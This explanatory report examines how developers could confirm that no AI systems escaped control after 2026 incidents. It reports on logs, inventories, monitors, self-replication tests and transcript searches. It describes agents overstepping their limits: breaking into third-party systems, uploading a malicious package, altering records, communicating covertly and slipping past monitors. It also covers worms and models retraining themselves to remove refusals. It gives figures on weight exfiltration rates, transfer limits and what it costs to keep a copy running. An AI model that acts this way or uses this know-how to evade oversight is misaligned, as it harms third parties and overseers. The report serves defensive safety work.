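Two independent searches that each find 80% of loose systems will together find 96%, because only 4% will be missed by both. But if 15% of loose systems leave no trace in the transcripts, and both searches cover only transcripts, together they can find at most 85%, even if each still finds 80%. Suppose the expected number of other loose systems before any search is one (L = 1). If the first search finds nothing, the chance that none remain is 82%. A second empty search would raise that to 96% if the searches were independent, but only to about 86% at most if they share this blind spot.

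Sergeant multiplies the probabilities of missing an infection only when searches cover different animals or herds. When searches overlap, his method lowers each herd's estimated chance of infection after the first search finds nothing, so a second negative search counts as weaker evidence that the herd is uninfected. This still assumes that the second test has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. If neither test can detect a particular strain, repeating them will not help.

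AI models that review transcripts can also share blind spots. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, on the incidents it already knew about. They missed the incident Anthropic found most troubling, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was being done. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might well make the same mistake, but a check of which internet addresses the run had contacted would not depend on the model's account. A mediocre search of network records may therefore add more than another excellent search of transcripts. Shared blind spots also make it unreliable to estimate the number of missed cases from the overlap between two lists.

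### What a developer would need to show about copied weights

No single record covers all the meanings of "loose". To show that no weights have got out, investigators first need an inventory of every checkpoint, every model derived from it, and every place where a copy is stored, so that they know which machines' logs to read. Inventories can be incomplete, as OpenAI learned when it found another checkpoint after its lock-down. A good inventory can rule out a forgotten copy on the machines that staff checked, but not a copy that someone made without registering it.

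Access logs for the storage systems record which accounts read the weights and when. If staff can match every read to a known job, nobody took the file directly from storage while the logs were running. But inference servers load the weights as part of their normal work, so an intruder who controlled one could take the copy already there without leaving an unusual entry. The logs also don't show who was using an authorised account. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, which lowers the risk of theft and leaves fewer log entries to explain. OpenAI has also promised tighter control over access to its weights.

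Network transfer records can provide the strongest evidence, because model weights are so large. If every route out of the machines holding a one-terabyte model is metered, and less than a terabyte left in total, no full-size copy went out over the network. Staff should compare the total with the size of the smallest usable version, since a developer may also keep compressed ones. They should add up transfers over weeks instead of looking only for a sudden burst, because a terabyte spread over 30 days comes to less than 400 kilobytes a second. The test might be conclusive for an internal research model with few users, but it is harder to apply to a popular commercial model, whose replies to customers could add up to more data than the weights.

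These records do not cover routes where nobody measured traffic, drives carried out of the building, or transfers made before the records began. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so there are far fewer permitted routes to check. Summaries of such records also need careful reading. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction "in the reviewed logs" does not mean that nothing got out.

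### Evidence about harnesses, internal runs and leftovers

A harness running elsewhere can be detected through the credentials it uses to call a model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that unusual identity-related activity set off the July 19 alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. To rule out a stray harness using its models, a developer would have to match each active key to an owner who can account for its use. Revoking all the doubtful keys would be quicker and would stop such a harness even if no one had found it.

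Shared credentials make this matching much harder. OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the package store, so its appearance in a log was not enough to identify the agent using it. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July. Even perfect records at one developer cannot rule out a harness that has switched to another company's model. Only that company could see the traffic, and it may have no reason to find it odd.

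To check for unauthorised internal runs, a developer can compare the jobs on its machines with the jobs that staff approved, and check that the jobs account for the computing time used. This can exclude a large job that nobody launched. It would not have caught most of the July activity, because OpenAI's staff had launched those agents, and it could also miss a small job hidden inside a large approved one. To find misconduct inside an approved run, someone has to examine its transcripts, its network connections and records from the machines it ran on.

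Ruling out anything the agents left behind requires another inventory, covering accounts, keys, programs and files. Revoking their original credentials is not enough, because agents had left an unauthorised account, as well as scripts in the package store that let them run commands. Axios reports that the credentials they reached later were tied to several internal systems. Each of those systems then needed its own check. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy can rule out leftovers on that machine, unless the agents had altered the copy, but it can't rule out an account on an outside service unknown to the developer. Rebuilding can also destroy evidence, so it mattered that OpenAI preserved the old package store's storage when it took the system offline.

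### Whether anyone can trust the records

All these records lose much of their value if agents could have changed them, as METR found the July agents trying to do. A developer can guard against this by sending records, as they are made, to a separate system where the agents' credentials do not work and nobody can edit old entries. The developer would then have to show that these protections worked throughout the incident, including any hours when agents had administrator rights. That would rule out later edits, but an entry could still have been false from the start, like the disguised commands in some of the July transcripts. Comparing the transcript with a record made by a different machine can expose such entries, since an agent would have to falsify both consistently.

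Outside verification can check whether the developer has misread its records or described them selectively. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. They note that public incident databases, which rely on voluntary reports, usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

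How much an outside investigation can rule out depends heavily on who sets its limits. In the six-day investigation at OpenAI, OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood mainly studied, though the investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement helped even before the investigators reported anything, because staff found the missing transcripts while preparing records for them. But outside investigators who rely on a developer's own logs can do little more than report where records are missing.

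## Tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running

Whether a loose copy is plausible depends partly on whether a model could copy itself and keep the copy running without human help. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2023. By 2026, agents could complete the whole copying process on machines that the testers had left easy to enter. Keeping a copy running while people try to remove it is harder and has been tested much less.

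### What a copy would need

In 2024 METR introduced a scenario it calls "rogue replication", in which AI systems can get and maintain the resources they need to run without people, and can avoid shutdown.

To copy itself, a model first needs access to its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model normally can't read its own weights. But an agent working on a computer that stores them could copy them like any other file. Agents that run on commercial models usually don't have this access, because the developer keeps the weights on separate servers.

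The copy then needs chips with enough memory to run it. Someone has to pay for them, or the agent has to break into machines that already have them. Renting them means opening an account, passing any checks by the provider, and paying every month. An agent might earn the money, steal it, or make it with stolen computing time. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

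The agent would then have to keep itself running as hardware fails, keys expire and providers close accounts. METR lists setting up a model server that can survive hardware failures among the tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours. The agent would have to do this sort of work repeatedly while hiding from fraud investigators, the police and the owners of any machines it had taken over.

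A harness that calls someone else's model avoids most of these problems, but only for as long as its key works.

### How size limits theft and raises the cost of running

The one-terabyte model from the earlier example has a trillion parameters at one byte each, or eight trillion bits in total. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about nine days at 10 megabits a second. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 chips. The largest models may be several times bigger, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters.

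| Parameters | Size at one byte each | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second | 80-gigabyte chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 36 minutes | 6 hours | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 9 days | 13 |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 46 days | 63 |

The size of a model's weights doesn't by itself prevent theft. Over a 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy. The developer can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, but that mainly delays the theft. In the July incident, agents had administrator rights over OpenAI's package store for nine days before staff took it offline. If agents ever held a machine with access to the weights for that long, a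 limit of 10 megabits a second would only just keep them from copying a full terabyte. A limit on the total amount of data that can leave is safer, because it works even if nobody notices the transfer.

A thief can also shrink the file. Storing each parameter in half a byte roughly halves the file size, the transfer time and the number of chips needed, but makes the model somewhat worse. Real files don't shrink quite as much. In Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, a one-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter took up 768 megabytes instead of the expected 500.

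Running the copy costs more than moving it. The trillion-parameter model needs more than the 13 chips required to hold it, because the server also needs memory for work in progress. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, two eight-chip servers would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month. A 5-trillion-parameter model on 64 chips would cost about $92,000 a month. A criminal group could afford either. An agent starting with nothing would have to raise the money or find a cluster whose owner wouldn't notice the loss of 16 or 64 expensive chips. At the same rate, a model with 27 billion parameters needs one chip and costs about $1,440 a month, which would be much easier to earn or steal.

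An escaped model wouldn't have to pay for 16 more chips each time it started another agent, because one set of weights can serve many agents.

### Early tests of the separate steps

Researchers at Fudan University in China began publishing replication tests in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of these tests Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, copied itself 70% of the time. The result drew attention because developers had treated self-replication as a serious warning sign. But the testers had given the model direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in or find hardware. The test mostly measured whether the model could install software, including itself, on a computer it was allowed to use.

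The UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025) to cover more of the problem. It tests whether a model can obtain resources, copy out a model's weights, set that model up on new hardware, and keep it running there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 types of task.

That score counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 52% of the time. Allowing ten attempts may be fair for fixing a broken installation, where a failure does little harm, but it is too generous for opening a fraudulent account or entering a guarded network, where the first failure may alert someone. RepliBench also scored the steps separately. If an agent needs to complete five steps in a row and has an independent 50% chance at each, it completes all five only about 3% of the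 time.

### Tests of the whole sequence

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research combined these steps in one test. They started an agent on one machine and gave it a target machine running a website with one easily exploited security flaw and no defences. The agent had to get in, copy a model and its harness to the target, and start the model there. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

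The testers told the agent to replicate, put the weights where it could reach them, provided a target with suitable chips, and turned off the harness's usual requirement that a person approve commands. The agent had to find the flaw and work out the installation itself.

Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in copying its own weights in 19% of runs on two 80-gigabyte chips. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in copying its own in 33% of runs on one chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could not copy themselves because their weights were on their developers' servers, so the testers had them install another company's model, Qwen3.5-122B. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, the highest rate in the study, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%.

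The main difficulty was making the copy after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the helper agent it started for the copying found the model files in only 26%. Better models tend to stop making mistakes like this. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while the successor released nine months later succeeded in 81%. One expert told Live Science that this trajectory was the real novelty.

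All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Counting refusals as failures would lower their rates to about 7% and 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense because Air and colleagues were measuring ability, but the published rates overstate how often a model given these instructions would produce a copy.

The testers also examined whether a copy could make further copies. They placed four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the testers then stopped it. They had provided every machine and every flaw. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.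 In a larger series where each copy had to launch the next agent by itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

### Spreading through a larger network

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human input. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested one directed by a language model small enough to run on a single chip. The worm had to find a weakness in each machine, gain administrator rights and start an independent copy of its program. It had ready-made tools to help with the copying.

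The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4, in up to seven generations. It therefore copied itself to about 62% of the network, and 88% of the machines where it had the access it needed. It also used published security advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended.

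Single agents often failed, but the worm kept going because other copies returned to the difficult machines. This is a reason not to dismiss low success rates per attempt, at least when failed attempts have no consequences, as in this network. The researchers had deliberately made the machines vulnerable and had not tried to make the worm stealthy.

In this design, a machine with a suitable chip can run the model for copies on weaker machines, so the 20.4 figure is not a count of separate sets of weights.

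Anthropic asked whether an AI worm could run without any data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes several separate experiments, which some coverage conflated. In one, the researchers themselves split Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a job that required an agent to write 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

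In another experiment, the researchers told an agent to spread through eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that it reached seven in the remaining trial and that the model it was installing had eight billion parameters. GLM-5.2 was therefore installing a much smaller model rather than copying itself. Smaller models tested as the agent completed many of the individual steps but couldn't put them together.

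Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the test was "engineered to succeed". The researchers used their own software to launch the agents and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the missing login, said that it made the result an upper bound, and wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's criticism applies better to the headlines than to the experiment, which was mainly meant to test whether agents could get a model running on unfamiliar devices. They did well, with a nine-billion-parameter model getting another model working on eight of nine types of hardware.

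The study's forecast is less secure. It has small models matching GLM-5.2 on these tasks by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if that proves right, the tests used machines without logins, so a model that matched the score would still have to break into real ones. The history of ordinary malware makes such break-ins easy to imagine, which may be why Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices with no AI in it, infected more than two million machines at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. According to 华尔街见闻, the Anthropic researchers estimated that an AI worm on that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output equal to roughly 40 data-centre chips. That is a modest amount of computing, but it would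 be spread across so many devices that nobody could switch it off in one place.

### The open-weight route

An agent can continue a task outside its developer's control without copying its own weights. It can rent or break into a machine, download an open-weight model, and give that model its instructions, notes and stolen keys. The new system would be a successor rather than a copy, but this makes little difference to anyone trying to shut it down.

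In some of the Palisade runs, the agent worked out that Qwen's weights were public and, without being prompted to, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often.

An agent that downloads and runs an open-weight model, instead of copying its own weights, avoids several of the obstacles to an escape. It doesn't have to reach the guarded machines where its developer keeps the weights. Nothing large leaves the developer's network, so transfer limits wouldn't block the escape and storage logs wouldn't show it. The download looks like thousands of legitimate ones. The company that made the open-weight model can't turn it off, because it doesn't control the computers on which people run it. Even if a developer proved that its own weights never left its network, one of its agents could still have started an uncontrolled system.

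The successor would be less capable than a frontier model, though perhaps not by much. On Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single chip, but remained far behind Claude Opus 4.6. The gap widens quickly with smaller models, and one with a billion parameters would not evade a fraud team for long. Saxton put a model of that size on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

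Some people doubt the open-weight route for economic reasons. The best open-weight models are expensive and awkward to host, and a rogue system would have to compete for chips with businesses that run them more efficiently. This is a good argument against many such systems supporting themselves on legitimate income. It is weaker against a single agent on one rented chip, or against agents on stolen hardware that someone else pays for.

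Open-weight models also make refusals less useful as a safeguard. For *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, security researchers at Irregular gave a coding agent a routine maintenance job on an application that ran on an open-weight model. The same model also powered future instances of the agent. The agent retrained and replaced the model, although nobody had told it to do either. The experiments also showed that training started by an agent can remove a model's learned refusals. A model that refuses to replicate in most test runs may therefore stop refusing once an agent can modify it.

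### Surviving against defenders

Whether a spreading system grows or dies out depends on how quickly people remove it. Suppose each copy makes n attempts to spread before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each copy then produces np new copies on average, and their number can grow steadily only if np is greater than 1. Each copy would need at least 17 attempts at the 6% success rate of Palisade's self-launching runs, or at least four at Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% rate can't be used here because Opus leaves behind a copy of Qwen, and Qwen would make the next attempt.

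Defenders can lower p by patching machines and separating networks, and lower n by speeding up detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that these ordinary measures, along with revoking credentials and isolating infected machines, still block the worm's routes. The laboratory rates come from networks without such defences, so the real p is probably lower, though it could rise over time. Anthropic found that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

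A copy that pays for its computing and attracts no attention doesn't need to spread. How well a model handles long, messy work is better evidence for that case, and METR estimated this in November 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes for this model. Its aggressive projection for April 2026 was about 13 and a half hours, and it judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what rogue replication requires. It expected agents to do worse in the real world than on tests, especially with people trying to catch them, and called rogue replication very unlikely within six months.

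That judgement depended partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. It also covered only the period to spring 2026, and models have become much more capable since. By March 2026, METR thought that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, as described earlier. Such an agent already has the weights, and the company pays for its chips and electricity, so this finding doesn't show that a copy could support itself outside. But it does mean that the earlier "very unlikely" can't be assumed to hold through the end of the year.

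### Whether a model would try

In the replication tests described so far, the testers told the agents to copy themselves, so the results don't show how often an agent would try without being told to. Other experiments give some idea. Air and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite a 2024 study in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced.

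*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a more realistic version of the first kind of test. The agent has to keep a service available while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down to save resources. Copying itself is a sensible way to do this, and the researchers look at whether it goes beyond its limits in doing so. An agent could therefore end up with unauthorised copies without having survival as a goal, much as the July agents attacked Hugging Face to fool a scorer.

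But researchers choose these situations because they are likely to provoke copying, so a rate of one half under such pressure is almost no guide to the rate among millions of ordinary runs. The July incident is more informative about that, since nobody designed it as a replication test. The agents made no known attempt to start another AI system, but they already had a working model and might have behaved differently if they had expected someone to cut them off.

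Developers now give replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision made it a checkpoint that did not require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer holds up a release. Both companies have since released more capable models than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest models in Palisade's published results.

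## What developers found when they searched their own records

Developers keep transcripts of their agents' training and test runs, so after the July attack these archives were the obvious place to look for other escapes. If an agent had copied a model to someone else's machines, the transcript of that run should be in the archive, and someone reading it could learn that a copy had got out. The archive would not record what the copy did afterwards on those machines, nor would it reveal a theft by a person.

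Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from searches of their own records. Anthropic's are easier to judge because it gave the number of transcripts, explained how it chose them and reported what its first attempt missed.

### Anthropic's first scan

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. On the first day, staff found transcripts in which this might have happened and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents. These involved six of the 141,006 runs they reviewed.

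All six runs were exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. They used test environments from Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first incident, one of the fictional companies shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, mentioned earlier, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials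 Claude used to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the upload only when it read its own transcripts. A developer that waits for victims to complain will miss cases like these. The earliest incident dated from April, and the record of it had been in the archive for about three months, but staff found all three incidents in about a day once they looked.

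Anthropic also wrote that "in none of these situations did Claude exfiltrate itself" or deliberately try to escape its test environment. OpenAI's main accounts of the July attack leave the question of self-exfiltration open. Anthropic added that these evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, which would make self-exfiltration harder. But the statement covers only those three incidents, and Anthropic made it a week after the search began.

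The company has since withdrawn another claim from the same post. In July it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. After closer study, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. This correction barely weakens the statement about exfiltration, because copying a model's weights should leave traces in both transcripts and network logs, while investigators have to infer a model's beliefs from its reasoning and can easily get them wrong.

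### The missed transcripts and the wider scan

Anthropic relied on AI agents for the first search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August. When Anthropic scanned that set, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company's preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe than the others. But it predates the earliest previously known break-in, which was in April, and nobody noticed it for at least six months.

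The break-ins happened because Anthropic was wrong about which tests were online, so a search limited to the tests it believed were online was likely to miss some of the most important runs. Searchers can avoid this by choosing records by a sign that the original mistake could not have affected.

Anthropic's next scan covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the first. They included every transcript from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first searched all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, regardless of how the test was supposed to be set up. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found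 the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

No other developer has published evidence this strong about break-ins over the internet during its own tests. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of uncontrolled system. The first stage of Anthropic's search excluded about 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access. An agent that started unapproved jobs on Anthropic's own cluster might never have used a public address, so its transcript could easily have been among those excluded. Anthropic also doesn't mention searching customer conversations, which is where a harness running elsewhere on a stolen key would appear, if it appeared at all.

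There may also be milder cases that "similar or worse severity" doesn't cover, such as an agent posting a message on a stranger's website. Anthropic gives no count of these, so its four incidents can't be compared with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action during a run, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The cyberattack filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The filters in Claude Code, its programming product, would have blocked two of the three when the product was working without step-by-step approval. The offline monitors, which read the reasoning after a run, caught every incident except Mythos 5's.

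This failure matters more than the successes for finding past escapes, because a live monitor covers only the runs that take place after it is switched on. To check old runs, a developer needs something like the offline monitor, the type that failed. The scan of 481 million transcripts did find the Mythos 5 incident, perhaps because its first stage searched for network addresses and ignored how the model explained its actions.

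OpenAI ran a similar test and wrote in its technical report that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Both companies tested improved monitors on incidents they already understood, so the monitors would probably do worse on a new kind of incident. OpenAI acknowledges that when it reviewed old runs, it had improved its detection of this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight".

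### OpenAI's review of old runs

OpenAI's staff used AI tools to review the agents' reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of training and evaluation runs. They mainly wanted to know how severe the misbehaviour was and how training had encouraged it, so the published results are mostly trends. In one training run, for example, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply.

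The wider investigation also showed that the trouble had started earlier and spread further than first reported. On May 13, nearly two months before the attack, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to search for a missing file. By June 17, agents were holding two-way conversations on a second copy of the package store.

OpenAI had been monitoring its models' reasoning before this happened, but it had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used and paid less attention to research runs. As at Anthropic, the evidence was already in the company's records, but few people or monitors were checking that part of them.

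It is hard to know how much confidence to place in OpenAI's review, because the company has not said what share of its runs the "millions" represent, how many unauthorised actions it found in them, or how often its method misses a case. Its autumn disclosures suggest that the early results were far from complete.

### What OpenAI removed

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders also ended six "pods", the units in which a cluster runs programs, that its models had created. These pods are the closest thing in the disclosures to an unauthorised internal run that was still going when staff found it. However, a harness inside a pod would still need a model to call.

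Some leftovers were harder to see. On July 9 an agent had begun trying to replace a trusted file in the package store with one it controlled. It succeeded, and any test machine that later requested the trusted file could have run the agent's code instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. A search for strange new accounts or programs would have missed the substitution, because the file still had its proper name.

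Responders can only remove what they find, so OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and started rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage. It first cut off the research environment's outbound connections and eventually removed the package store from that environment. Between July 9 and July 13, agents had also kept stolen credentials and attack files in a stranger's account on another firm's storage service. OpenAI could not take the same steps outside the company, so it had to arrange for someone to preserve that material as evidence and then take it down.

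### The checkpoint that turned up late

On July 29, six days after the reported lock-down of the research model's family, OpenAI found a checkpoint from that family still in service. It was running on the company's own machines, and presumably someone there had started it for a legitimate reason, so it was not an escaped model. It was still an accidental test of the company's inventory, because OpenAI had missed it while searching its own data centres for a known family of models, a few days after a very public incident.

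OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests why it was overlooked. If a company lists its running models by asking teams what they use, or by looking at where most requests go, it will tend to miss a model that hardly anyone uses. A checkpoint that sits in storage and handles no requests would be even harder to find. Staff would have to search the storage itself for files of about the right size, or check records of which checkpoint each training job started from and what it produced. A search by filename will miss renamed copies.

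OpenAI hasn't said how many checkpoints the family contained, so it's hard to judge how complete the first inventory was. If it missed one of ten, it was 90% complete, and if it missed one of 200, it was 99.5% complete. Both figures would be too high if more checkpoints remained undiscovered after July 29.

OpenAI has also begun replacing the encryption keys for the stored checkpoints. Once it has finished, the old keys will no longer open the files, including any copies in that storage that staff overlooked. This would not affect a copy that someone had already decrypted and taken.

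### How outside investigators checked that their records were complete

The investigators from METR and Redwood started with the same difficulty, because OpenAI chose which transcripts to show them. OpenAI picked the first batch of about 285 by searching for known signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents that did what the searchers already knew about. At the investigators' third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first batch. It selected these by a simpler rule, taking every run in the test from July 7 to 13 whose transcript contained the name of the main message board together with the prefix agents used for their messages.

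To find out how much was still missing, METR compared its set of transcripts with a dump of the board, which recorded messages whether or not the sender's transcript was in the set. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the action that had posted it. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

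The transcripts contained somewhat less, a bit over 90% of the activity, because many were incomplete. When an agent's computing environment reset, the record of its latest actions could disappear, and some transcripts appeared to end early.

This is a better test than planting cases in at least one respect, because the sampled messages were real and nobody had designed them to be findable. It also takes few enough resources that any developer could repeat it. A sample of 100 still leaves some uncertainty. If the investigators had traced 97 of the messages, for instance, the true share could have been as low as about 92% at 95% confidence. The check would also miss an agent that read the board but never posted, or one that used another channel. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package store. The investigators thought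 this was about right but did not examine it carefully.

Agents had also altered some of the records, so even a nearly complete set of transcripts can't be assumed to be accurate throughout.

METR and Redwood then had to review all the transcripts. Most were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so they gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. These checks showed that one agent had overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another had made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

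Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, a problem similar to the one that defeated Anthropic's offline monitor. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

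The completeness figures cover one message board during one week. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of incidents, so the most careful outside check so far was not designed to find other cases.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI's incident was small enough for staff to review every run. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, on the morning of July 28. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised actions had started on July 25, so they went unnoticed for up to three days.

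Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. Ten runs included unauthorised actions. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). Sol took two such actions in that run. The 21% is not a rate of separate escapes, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. Some runs were also linked. An agent had left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed these instructions.

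AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and it has been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's own scans can't replace that audit, because its September assessment excludes AISI's runs, even though an Anthropic model took almost all the unauthorised actions in them. An outside tester's runs can go unchecked unless the tester or the developer takes responsibility for checking them.

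Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Anthropic reconstructed an exercise like the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded its package. In the reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true.

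The disagreement affects how to interpret future searches. If better training explains the improvement, fewer incidents in test records should mean fewer incidents elsewhere too. But if the models have only become better at recognising tests, those records could show fewer incidents while behaviour outside tests stays the same.

### Meta's disclosure

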